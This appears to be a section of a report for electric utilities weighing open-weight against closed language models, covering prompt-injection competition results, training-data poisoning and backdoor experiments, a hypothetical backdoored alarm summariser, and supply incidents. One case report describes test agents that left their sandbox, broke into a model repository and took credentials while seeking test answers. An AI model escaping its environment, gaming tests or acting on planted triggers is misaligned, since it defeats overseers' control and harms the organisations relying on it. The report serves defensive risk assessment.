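Another comparison comes from a large public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with CAISI, its British counterpart and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people tried about 272,000 attacks against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it.

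One scenario resembles a failure that could occur in an outage-review tool. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and text hidden in a marketing message causes the assistant to mark an important deadline notice as read and omit it from the summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to look further.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. The Claude and GPT models were notably more resistant than the rest, which included four open-weight models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL and Meta's SecAlign 70B. Contestants' attacks succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37.

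These rates don't predict how often a deployed tool would fail. Contestants could see the conversation, knew which action they had to trigger, and could spend more effort on some models than on others. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, but this probably didn't affect the ranking much, because the contestants didn't know which model they were attacking.

Dziemian and colleagues then ran up to 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models and two additional ones, which makes the comparison more even. Attack success rates are much higher in this test because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

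| Model | Weights | Success rate of the rerun attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open-weight | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2 | Open-weight | 35% |
| Kimi K2 with step-by-step reasoning | Open-weight | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

A utility that chose Nova or Gemini 2.5 Pro because it was closed would have been using a more vulnerable model than the open-weight Kimi K2. But all the models with very low attack success rates were closed.

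The reruns also show that whether an attack transfers from one model to another depends on how resistant the two are. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. An attacker who practises on a weak model may therefore learn little about a strong one, while an attack good enough to beat the strongest is likely to work on almost any model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says such attacks may exploit weaknesses that the models share in how they follow instructions.

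### Newer tests disagree about the ranking

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found a less consistent difference between closed and open-weight models. Injections compromised 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, one of the more resistant models in the competition, and 20.9% for Qwen2.5-14B, a much older and smaller open-weight model. Other closed models had lower rates, at 8.4% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano and 12.6% for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 3.2%, but *INFUSE* warns against reading this as robustness because a spending limit cut its runs short.

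Different models may be vulnerable to different techniques, which would help explain such disagreements. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides injections into six classes and 34 techniques according to how the attacker constructs the text. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a model's real robustness is no better than its lowest R(c), the share of scenarios it survives when the attacker may use only class c. A test that omits the class with the lowest R(c) will overstate the model's robustness, however many attacks it includes.

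Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's closed model Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker concentrated on a single technique. Most benchmarks use weaker attacks. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 attack papers and found that 14 used automated search, while defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on attacks from simple templates.

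Damianakis and Psounis built an automated attacker that tries every technique in turn and improves the attempts that fail. In November 2026 they used it on two recent models, the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B and the closed Claude Haiku 5.5. It found successful attacks on Qwen in all six classes and with more than 90% of the techniques. Haiku was more resistant, though not immune. This is one of the few comparisons between models of the same generation, but it includes only one model of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of open weights from everything else that Anthropic and Alibaba (Qwen's developer) do differently.

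### Size and release date

Many comparisons set small, old open-weight models against large, new closed ones. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections into documents that models use to write compliance records. The attacks succeeded 83.8% to 89.7% of the time on three open-weight models, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. These results are not strong evidence for closed models, because the open-weight models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters each and Sonnet 5 is about two years newer than most of them.

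GPT-4o is a better match by date because OpenAI released it in 2024, the same year as two of the three open-weight models. It still did about 30 points better than them. However, it was probably much larger, and the 45-point gap between the two closed models is wider than the gap between GPT-4o and any open-weight model.

The average also doesn't show that attacks that falsified the content of a record succeeded against GPT-4o every time, a weakness that would matter to a utility. Sonnet 5 resisted four other types of attack at least 95% of the time, so most of its failures must have come from attacks outside those four types.

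*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) has a similar mismatch. Its closed models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026, while its open-weight models are Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, from 2024 and early 2025. Any average across the two groups would partly measure a year or more of progress. The difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%) and its successor (16%) on the competition's reruns suggests how much one generation can matter.

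Size alone doesn't explain the results either. In the competition, the larger Claude models were more resistant than the smaller ones, but in *INFUSE* the small GPT-5-Nano did better than GPT-5. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but was easier to attack than Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest current model at the time.

### Safety training

A model's family and training seem to affect its resistance to attack more than its general ability does. Dziemian and colleagues reached this conclusion after finding only a weak link between ability and resistance (a correlation of −0.31, which could be due to chance). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a hard science test, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

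Open-weight models can also have good safety training, so the cleanest way to test for an effect of openness is to compare open-weight and closed models from the same developer. *aiXamine* (2026) allows this comparison for jailbreaks. On its scale, where 100 is best, OpenAI's larger open-weight model scored 91.9 and the closed GPT-5 scored 90.2. The open-weight model did better against attacks that adapt to the model's answers (88 against 75) but worse against requests in code or cipher (88 against 97). Among other models, the open-weight Qwen3.5 models scored above 99, higher than any closed model, while the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and the closed GPT-4o both scored near 51.

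Jailbreaks and injections are different attacks, so these scores don't necessarily apply to a tool that reads outage notes. The closest evidence on injections is Ye and colleagues' experiment on six OpenAI models. The closed models had no clear advantage against hidden commands, although the GPT-5 models did better with harmful requests. Overall, comparisons between models from the same company don't show that open-weight models are consistently less secure.

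Meta's SecAlign is a partial counterexample. This American open-weight model was among the less resistant in the competition, even though Meta trained it specifically to resist injection. But Meta built it on an older Llama model, and its developer differs from that of the OpenAI models, so date and developer confound this comparison too.

Recent Claude and GPT models have usually resisted injection better than the open-weight models tested beside them. Google's and Amazon's closed models have not done so reliably, so the evidence does not show that closed models are safer in general. The best open-weight models of 2026 are also far more resistant than those of 2025.

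### Filters and the attacker's access

Closed models usually come with the provider's filters. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI left these filters on and added none to the open-weight models, to test each model as a customer would receive it. This is the right comparison for a utility that plans to download a model and use it unprotected, but one that intends to install its own filter would learn more from a test in which both models had the same filter. CAISI's results can't show how much of the closed models' advantage came from the filters rather than the weights, although some of the filters target specific subjects, such as biology, and may do little against hijacking.

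How an open-weight model is hosted can also change its test results. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and warns that the developers' online services might behave differently, especially in security tests. A utility should therefore test the model in the hosting setup it will use.

In all these comparisons, the attackers could only send text and see the results. This is fair to the models, but it leaves out an advantage attackers have against open-weight ones, which is access to the weights. Ma and colleagues found that an attacker with the weights could do far more damage to an electricity forecast than one without them. No comparative test has measured this difference for a language model that reads grid documents. Such a test would be hard to run because nobody outside the provider can attack a closed model through its weights.

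CAISI used an automated search to measure how often attacks succeed after a given number of attempts. If attacks succeeded against an open-weight model and a closed model after 100 attempts each, the two would look equally safe by this measure, although only the closed model's provider would have had a chance to notice the attempts.

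## Experiments on tampering: poisoned data, backdoors and altered weights

The comparative tests used models as their developers released them. Someone could alter a model before a utility starts using it, by adding malicious text to its training data, training it further or editing its weights. In experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents have been enough to plant a simple backdoor, and some backdoors have survived the developer's later training. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a language model doing a grid task.

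### From the web to the utility's server

Pre-training uses text that automated programs copy from the web, so anyone who can publish online can try to add to it. There is far too much text for people to read. Hintersdorf and colleagues note that it is unclear whether developers of open models have checked their data for poisoned samples.

The developer then does post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This takes much less text, but some of it comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Some developers also use one model to teach another. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026), clean models learned from teacher models whose backdoor made them answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The students inherited the backdoor, but they also became better at refusing ordinary harmful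 requests, so a developer who looked only at the safety scores would have seen an improvement.

Several third parties may modify an open-weight model after its release. Some train it for special purposes and share the result. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes putting a backdoor into five open-weight models of different designs, all of which otherwise behaved normally. Others compress the model, storing each weight with fewer digits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. This changes most of the numbers in the file, so a utility can't check the compressed version simply by comparing it with the developer's original. The utility can avoid this problem by compressing the original itself.

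The file then sits in a download repository, where an intruder might replace it. Hugging Face, a widely used repository, has had a breach. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) points out that attackers can also edit the weights directly, so an attacker who gets hold of the file doesn't need any training data.

Finally, the utility adapts the model. *Testing Fine Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis* (2026) describes a fully offline planning system that combines fine-tuning on power-system material with document search. An insider or a supplier could tamper with either the fine-tuning or the document search. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that one attack on document search succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per targeted question. The attack left the weights unchanged, so checking the model file would not reveal it.

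| Stage | What a user of open weights can see | What a customer of a closed model can see |
|---|---|---|
| Web data | Nothing, unless the developer publishes the data | Nothing |
| Developer's post-training | The resulting weights, seldom the data | Nothing |
| Further training by a third party | The new weights and usually the original ones, seldom the data | Only what the vendor discloses |
| Compression | Everything, if the utility does it | Only what the provider discloses |
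| Download repository | Whether the file matches the developer's | Nothing, because the provider stores the model |
| Utility's own adaptation | Its own data and the resulting weights | Its own data, but not the weights |

Users of open-weight and closed models normally can't inspect the text from the first two stages. Users of open-weight models can inspect more from then on, but more people also have a chance to alter the model. Fewer people handle a closed model, but the customer has to trust all of them.

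### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes the largest published poisoning experiment. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also varied the amount of clean text and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

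Souly and colleagues tested a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in the input and write normally otherwise. They measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a text is an improbable sequence of tokens. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough.

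The 250 poisoned documents had the same effect on the largest model as on the smallest, which was surprising because the largest trained on far more text. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the effect had depended on this share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models. An attack on a Llama model needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data had 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. They also poisoned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so a customer can damage a closed model with bad training data without seeing its weights.

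These results don't show that 250 documents could plant a dangerous backdoor in a current model. Gibberish is one of the easiest behaviours to plant and would be one of the easiest to notice in a control room. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar warning about backdoors that steal data. The number of documents needed may also vary under other conditions, as *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far its training has progressed.

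An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments on web pages. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments. Of the comments they replaced with poisoned text in a simulation, 72% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the usual quality filters. The overall chance is therefore

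0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%, and an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But some developers use a model to rewrite their training text, and this removed gibberish poison while preserving about two-thirds of the false claims in another test. The exact attack that Souly and colleagues tested might therefore fail against such a developer, but a subtler one might not.

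Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This is true for the developer, but a utility with open weights can usually inspect only the model, and a customer of a closed model can inspect neither.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survived realistic post-training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive standard safety training, especially in larger models. But they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning finished models, which an outsider who can only post on the web cannot do.

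In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pre-training text of language models, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One version responded to a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other responded to ordinary file paths containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

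In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the ordinary trigger worked for 92.7% of requests and the rare one for 10.5%. A request counted as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. The ordinary trigger must therefore have worked in at least 8% of tries on average, and probably more, because some requests are easier to exploit than others. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command. They also did as well as clean models on tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

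The backdoor also succeeded more often in larger models. For the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but models of 4 billion parameters are too small to establish that.

The attack needed far more poisoned text than the gibberish experiment. The poisoned documents, roughly 500,000 of them, made up 0.1% of the training text. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked, but for only 1.4% of requests and in a single training run. Training a model to take a harmful action that survives post-training may therefore require many more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish.

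Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of size. They used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a competitor, and clean instruction training removed more of this bias from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The results may differ because the two studies planted different kinds of behaviour. Later training can gradually change a general preference, but it may not affect a backdoor if the trigger never appears in the new text.

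Backdoors can also survive a utility's own fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks Under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor designed to withstand repeated training on new tasks. It kept more than 99% of its effect in Qwen and Llama models.

### An alarm summariser with a hidden trigger

Suppose a utility uses a language model to summarize long lists of alarms. Someone has altered the model so that it leaves out any alarm containing the label for a type of transformer found at only two of the utility's substations. All its other summaries are accurate. When one of these transformers overheats, the summary mentions a communications fault and two minor voltage alarms but not the transformer.

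Before installing the model, the utility tested it on 10,000 batches of past alarms. If the label appears in one batch in 50,000, there is only an 18% chance that it appeared in the test. Even if it did appear, the utility might not have noticed the resulting omission, because a model that wrongly leaves something out of 2% of summaries would make about 200 such mistakes in the test anyway.

The utility's own alarm system supplies the label when the equipment fails, so the attacker doesn't have to send the model anything. Hu and colleagues' ordinary trigger works in much the same way. A filter can't remove the label without making the alarm useless.

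The utility could insert each label from its equipment list in turn into the same test alarm and check whether the alarm ever disappears. This would probably expose a one-label trigger. But if the trigger were a combination of two labels and the list had 20,000, the utility would have to try about 200 million pairs.

A trigger can also be a date, which no realistic test will contain unless someone changes the clock. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an experiment called SilentCall, in which agents behaved correctly until a chosen year, then sent out login details in at least 99.6% of triggered requests without mentioning it in their answers. Standard benchmarks didn't detect the backdoor, but monitoring the agents' tool calls could. Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's actions before they run. That wouldn't help with the alarm summariser, because the harm comes from a missing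 sentence and there is no action to check.

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a similar experiment with cybersecurity alerts. In its scenario, a critical-infrastructure company sorts alerts with a local open-weight model, then replaces it with a fine-tuned version that did better on a benchmark. Karlsen and Eilertsen fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on invented alerts, about 9% of which were malicious alerts from a user called Alice, mislabelled as harmless. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice. Their overall accuracy was 82.7%, compared with about 18% before fine-tuning.

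The scores suggest that the poisoned models may simply have labelled every alert harmless, rather than learning what Karlsen and Eilertsen call a perfect backdoor. Qwen scored 17.3% before fine-tuning, and both models scored 82.7% after poisoning. These scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the original Qwen labelled every alert malicious and the poisoned models labelled every alert harmless. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models handled malicious alerts from other users, which would settle the question. A recall test would immediately expose a model that dismissed every alert, but it might miss one that dismissed only Alice's alerts unless the test included enough of them.

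### Backdoors in other power-system models

Researchers have planted backdoors in several power-system models, none of them language models. In *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022), Bai, Wang and Li put one into a neural network that identifies which line has a fault. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who wants to suppress genuine fault alarms, as in the example above.

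*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows the consequences of tampering furthest. The team planted backdoors in models that forecast solar and other local generation, then used the forecasts to plan the operation of simulated distribution networks. Without the trigger, the forecasts were almost as accurate as a clean model's. When the trigger was present, plans for the most complex task were on average about 28% worse than the best possible plan, compared with 3% for a clean model.

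In one case, the forecast overestimated solar power, so the network's batteries didn't store enough energy for the evening. The operator had to buy power at peak prices and interrupt electric vehicle charging. When the simulation did not allow the operator to limit charging, the planning software could not find a workable plan.

A bad forecast from a language model would have the same consequences, but the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could plant such a backdoor in a language model. Chen and colleagues explicitly excluded forecasters based on language models. *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (2026) names backdoors in models from outside vendors as a subject for future work, and none of the threat studies listed in Xia's review of research on grid agents is about backdoors.

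The closest work on a language model is *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*, in which An, Liu and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes a model write malicious code for programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate equipment in factories and power plants. An engineer who installed the code would carry the fault from an office tool into operational technology, even if the model had no connection to the equipment.

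### Models from a rival state

Many open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American utility may worry that one of them contains a backdoor planted for the Chinese government. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) provides some relevant evidence. The security company asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs, sometimes adding irrelevant details about who they were for. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs requested without such details and in 27.2% of those requested for an industrial control system in Tibet.

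CrowdStrike ran 50 tasks five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, so each percentage is based on 250 programs. About 48 programs had serious flaws without the added details, and 68 had them with the Tibetan customer. A difference this large would arise by chance in about 3% of comparisons, so a few are to be expected among 120. But chance is unlikely to explain why the details that made the code significantly worse included mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all politically sensitive subjects in China. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied.

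CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the government's political line may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which made its code for those customers worse. Researchers call such harmful effects of narrow training on other tasks emergent misalignment. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also treats the intent as speculative.

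The small size of the effect supports CrowdStrike's explanation. A planted backdoor usually changes the model's behaviour sharply, as in SilentCall, where the agents behaved correctly before the chosen date and leaked data almost every time after it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote flawed code fairly often without any political words, and only somewhat more often with them. Such an unreliable fault would be of little use to an attacker, although one who wanted to avoid detection might accept a weak effect.

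A side effect of training can occur without an attacker. A utility may find one by running its usual tasks with the names, places and customers it deals with, but these tests are unlikely to reveal a planted backdoor.

Because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, CrowdStrike could run it without the filters on DeepSeek's online service and read the reasoning it produced before refusing. With a closed model, it would have been harder to tell whether the refusals came from the model or from the service around it. Even so, Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem suggests that testing can't rule out a backdoor.

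A utility that avoids Chinese models removes one possible attacker but leaves others. Poisoned web pages can end up in the training data of American and European developers too, and Mada reports that inserting a backdoor was simple regardless of where a model came from. A model with an American name in a public repository may be a copy that an unknown third party has trained further. Before installing it, the utility would need to know who has altered the file since its developer released it.

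## Case reports: breaches, withdrawals and loss of control over supply

A supplier can fail a utility even when nobody attacks the model itself. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and most customers lost access to them for more than two weeks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model repository Hugging Face. They do not seem to have altered any public models, but they got far enough to make such tampering a realistic possibility.

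### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, describes an intrusion that reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, and the models had left the test environment to look for the test's solutions.

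Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later Hugging Face timeline of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or software packages.

A utility would mainly want to know whether anyone had altered a model file. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. However, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents obtained write permissions and opened a store containing 136 keys, although the company's controls blocked 84 other operations on credential stores. The agents were apparently only trying to cheat on a test, so they had no reason to change a model, but an intruder with similar access who wanted to poison one might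 have tried.

If someone had replaced a model file, a utility that already had its own copy would have been safe. Anyone who downloaded the model during the two and a half days the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems would have been at risk. That could include a utility whose server downloads the model again at every restart, perhaps without the staff knowing. Checking the file against a hash (a short fingerprint of a file) recorded before the breach would have exposed the replacement.

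To investigate the attack, Hugging Face first sent records of it to leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model locally kept the credentials in the records from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

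Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in drawing this lesson, but a utility could easily run into the same problem. A hosted assistant might refuse to read the evidence when an engineer is investigating an intrusion into the SCADA system. Arranging access in advance can help. After the breach, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider use of its models.

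### Malicious files in public repositories

If a repository lets anyone upload files, attackers can add malicious ones without breaking in. Creative Collaboration's *Hugging Face and ClawHub compromised with hundreds of malicious AI models* (May 2026) reported hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and on ClawHub, a repository of add-on skills for agents. Some stole credentials, and others gave attackers access to the user's computer or used agents to mine cryptocurrency. The report is a secondary account and counts models and skills together, so it is a poor guide to the risk from model files alone.

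These files attack the computer that opens them, unlike the tampered models in the experiments, which ran normally but gave bad answers. A downloaded model is usually a folder of weights and configuration files, sometimes with program code. Rankiteo, which scores companies' security, lists a since-resolved vulnerability from February 2026 in which malicious configuration files could expose cloud credentials and login keys.

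If an engineer tries out an unfamiliar model on a workstation that stores passwords for the energy management system, malicious code in the model file could steal them as soon as the model loads. The model might still pass every accuracy test. Trying new models on an isolated computer would prevent most of the harm. Customers of closed models avoid this danger because they never open a model file, but they can still install a malicious skill for an agent that uses a closed model.

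### No recall and no automatic repairs

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Tech Policy Press argues that governments also have no practical way to contain a model's distribution after publication. The developer can delete the model's page or release a corrected version, but neither changes the copy already on a utility's server.

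Keeping its own copy of a model protects a utility from a withdrawal but also leaves it responsible for fixing the model's flaws. Suppose a developer learns that a certain style of note makes its model treat urgent outage requests as routine, and releases a corrected version. A utility that downloaded the old version may never hear about the flaw, because the developer doesn't know who its users are. Attackers may well hear about it, and can then look for organisations that still run the old version.

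If the utility does hear about a repaired version, it has to test that version and put it through its change process, which may take weeks. The provider of a hosted model could repair it for all its customers in a day, but they would then have a changed model that they had not tested.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Since Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that its other models stayed available.

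The government cited national security. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, and replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Customers lost access to the models. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, calls this the first time anyone had enforced export controls against a live AI model.

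Access returned in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to a select group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned for all customers on July 1. According to Newsday, Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations that the government had approved.

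Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for at least 18 days, or about 5% of a year. A service with guaranteed availability of 99.9% may be down for less than nine hours a year, so this interruption equalled about 50 years of permitted downtime.

A utility that had built an outage-review tool on Fable 5 would have lost it on a Friday evening, just before the nightly run. At an operator the size of CAISO, where reviewing a day's requests takes about 40 hours of staff time, about five people would suddenly have been needed to do that work. Losing the tool would probably not have harmed the grid, but some requests might have been delayed, and tired reviewers make more mistakes.

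The utility could have switched to another model, including one of Anthropic's. But safeguards that work with one model may not work with another, as *NRT-Bench* found, so the utility would have needed to choose and test the fallback in advance.

Operators outside the United States had more reason to worry. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, such as a Canadian operator's staff, and the partial return of Mythos in June was only for American organisations. If a provider could enforce a future order by nationality, Canadian control rooms might lose their model while American ones on the same interconnected grid kept it.

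The problem affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, which the company then released in stages. A delay does less harm than a withdrawal because nobody relies on the new model yet, but it could still hold up a planned replacement.

Customers can't easily predict the next such order. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the government imposed and lifted the controls without notifying or consulting the businesses that depended on the models. In the letter lifting the controls, the government reserved the right to reimpose them, without defining when. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that the government had still not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders did not know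 which models it covered.

The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware. Lawfare treats the timing as a deliberate response. The advertising may have been a response to the order, but Z.ai must have had the model nearly ready before then. A government could also forbid a utility to use a Chinese model. If the utility ran the model on its own hardware, it would have to shut the model down itself, and could plan the change rather than lose the service suddenly.

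### Changes to a model that stays available

RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reports that when Fable 5 returned, an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer in its place for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. Anthropic had used the same arrangement when it launched Fable 5, to prevent misuse in areas such as hacking. It said that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

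The average for a utility could be quite different. A utility's security staff routinely read notices about flaws in relays or control software, but a filter may misclassify these as preparations for an attack. A utility that had carefully tested Fable 5 might then receive some answers from a model it had never tested for the task.

Customers could see these substitutions, but Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's admission that another safeguard on Fable 5 had been invisible to users. That safeguard applied to requests about developing advanced language models, so it probably never affected grid work. Anthropic later called the invisibility "the wrong tradeoff" and began to show users when the safeguard took effect.

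Because Anthropic was admitting a mistake, its account is good evidence that a provider can change a hosted model's answers without its customers knowing, but it is not evidence that providers do so often. A local model's answers can also change if someone alters its file, its settings or the software that runs it, but the utility's own staff control all three.

### The Pentagon's case against a supplier

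The US Defense Department has argued in court that a supplier's control over its model is a security risk. According to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, the dispute began when Anthropic declined to remove two restrictions on the use of its model for lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of American citizens. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk twice, under two different laws, and the cases went to different courts. A federal court in California provisionally blocked one designation on March 26, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington declined on April 8 to suspend the other. At a hearing on May 19, the government argued that the military and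 its vendors could not rely on Anthropic because the company might cut off service over its "ideological" views (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

The preliminary decisions in March and April did not settle whether the government's argument was right. In April the appeals court left the designation in place but promised a quick review because Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm in the meantime.

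The dispute is about military purchasing and puts no duty on utilities, although a utility that supplies a military base might need legal advice on whether it counts as a vendor. The government's argument would apply to any provider that can cut off a hosted model. The argument is about what a provider might do, so it is not evidence that Anthropic had interfered with anyone's model.

The Pentagon worried that Anthropic would cut off customers because of its own views. Anthropic did cut off its customers less than a month after the May hearing, but because another department of the same government ordered it to. A utility that considered only its supplier's intentions would have missed this risk.

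### Outages and intrusions at providers

Hosted models also become unavailable for ordinary reasons, such as a failed server or a broken internet connection. If a service is available 99.9% of the time and its failures are unrelated to the weather, an alarm assistant that relies on it will be unavailable in about one grid disturbance in a thousand. But a storm that damages power lines may also damage the utility's communications, so the real figure could be much higher. Running the model locally removes the dependence on an outside connection, but a small utility with a single server may lose service to hardware failures more often than a large provider with many.

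An intruder could also break into a provider's systems, as the agents did at Hugging Face. Stolen contact details could help an attacker send a convincing email to the engineer who manages a utility's account. Stolen conversations would be much worse because they might contain network diagrams or outage plans. Anthropic requires customers' data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. An intruder who reached those records might find a month of a utility's prompts.

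### How the failures compare

| Event | Closed model through a provider | Open-weight model on the utility's server |
|---|---|---|
| A government orders the supplier to stop | The model may stop the same day | The installed copy keeps running |
| An intruder enters the supplier's systems | Stored prompts and the running model may be at risk | New downloads may be at risk |
| The developer finds a fault | The provider can repair it, perhaps without notice | The fault remains until the utility acts |
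| The utility's internet connection fails | The model is unavailable | The model can keep working |

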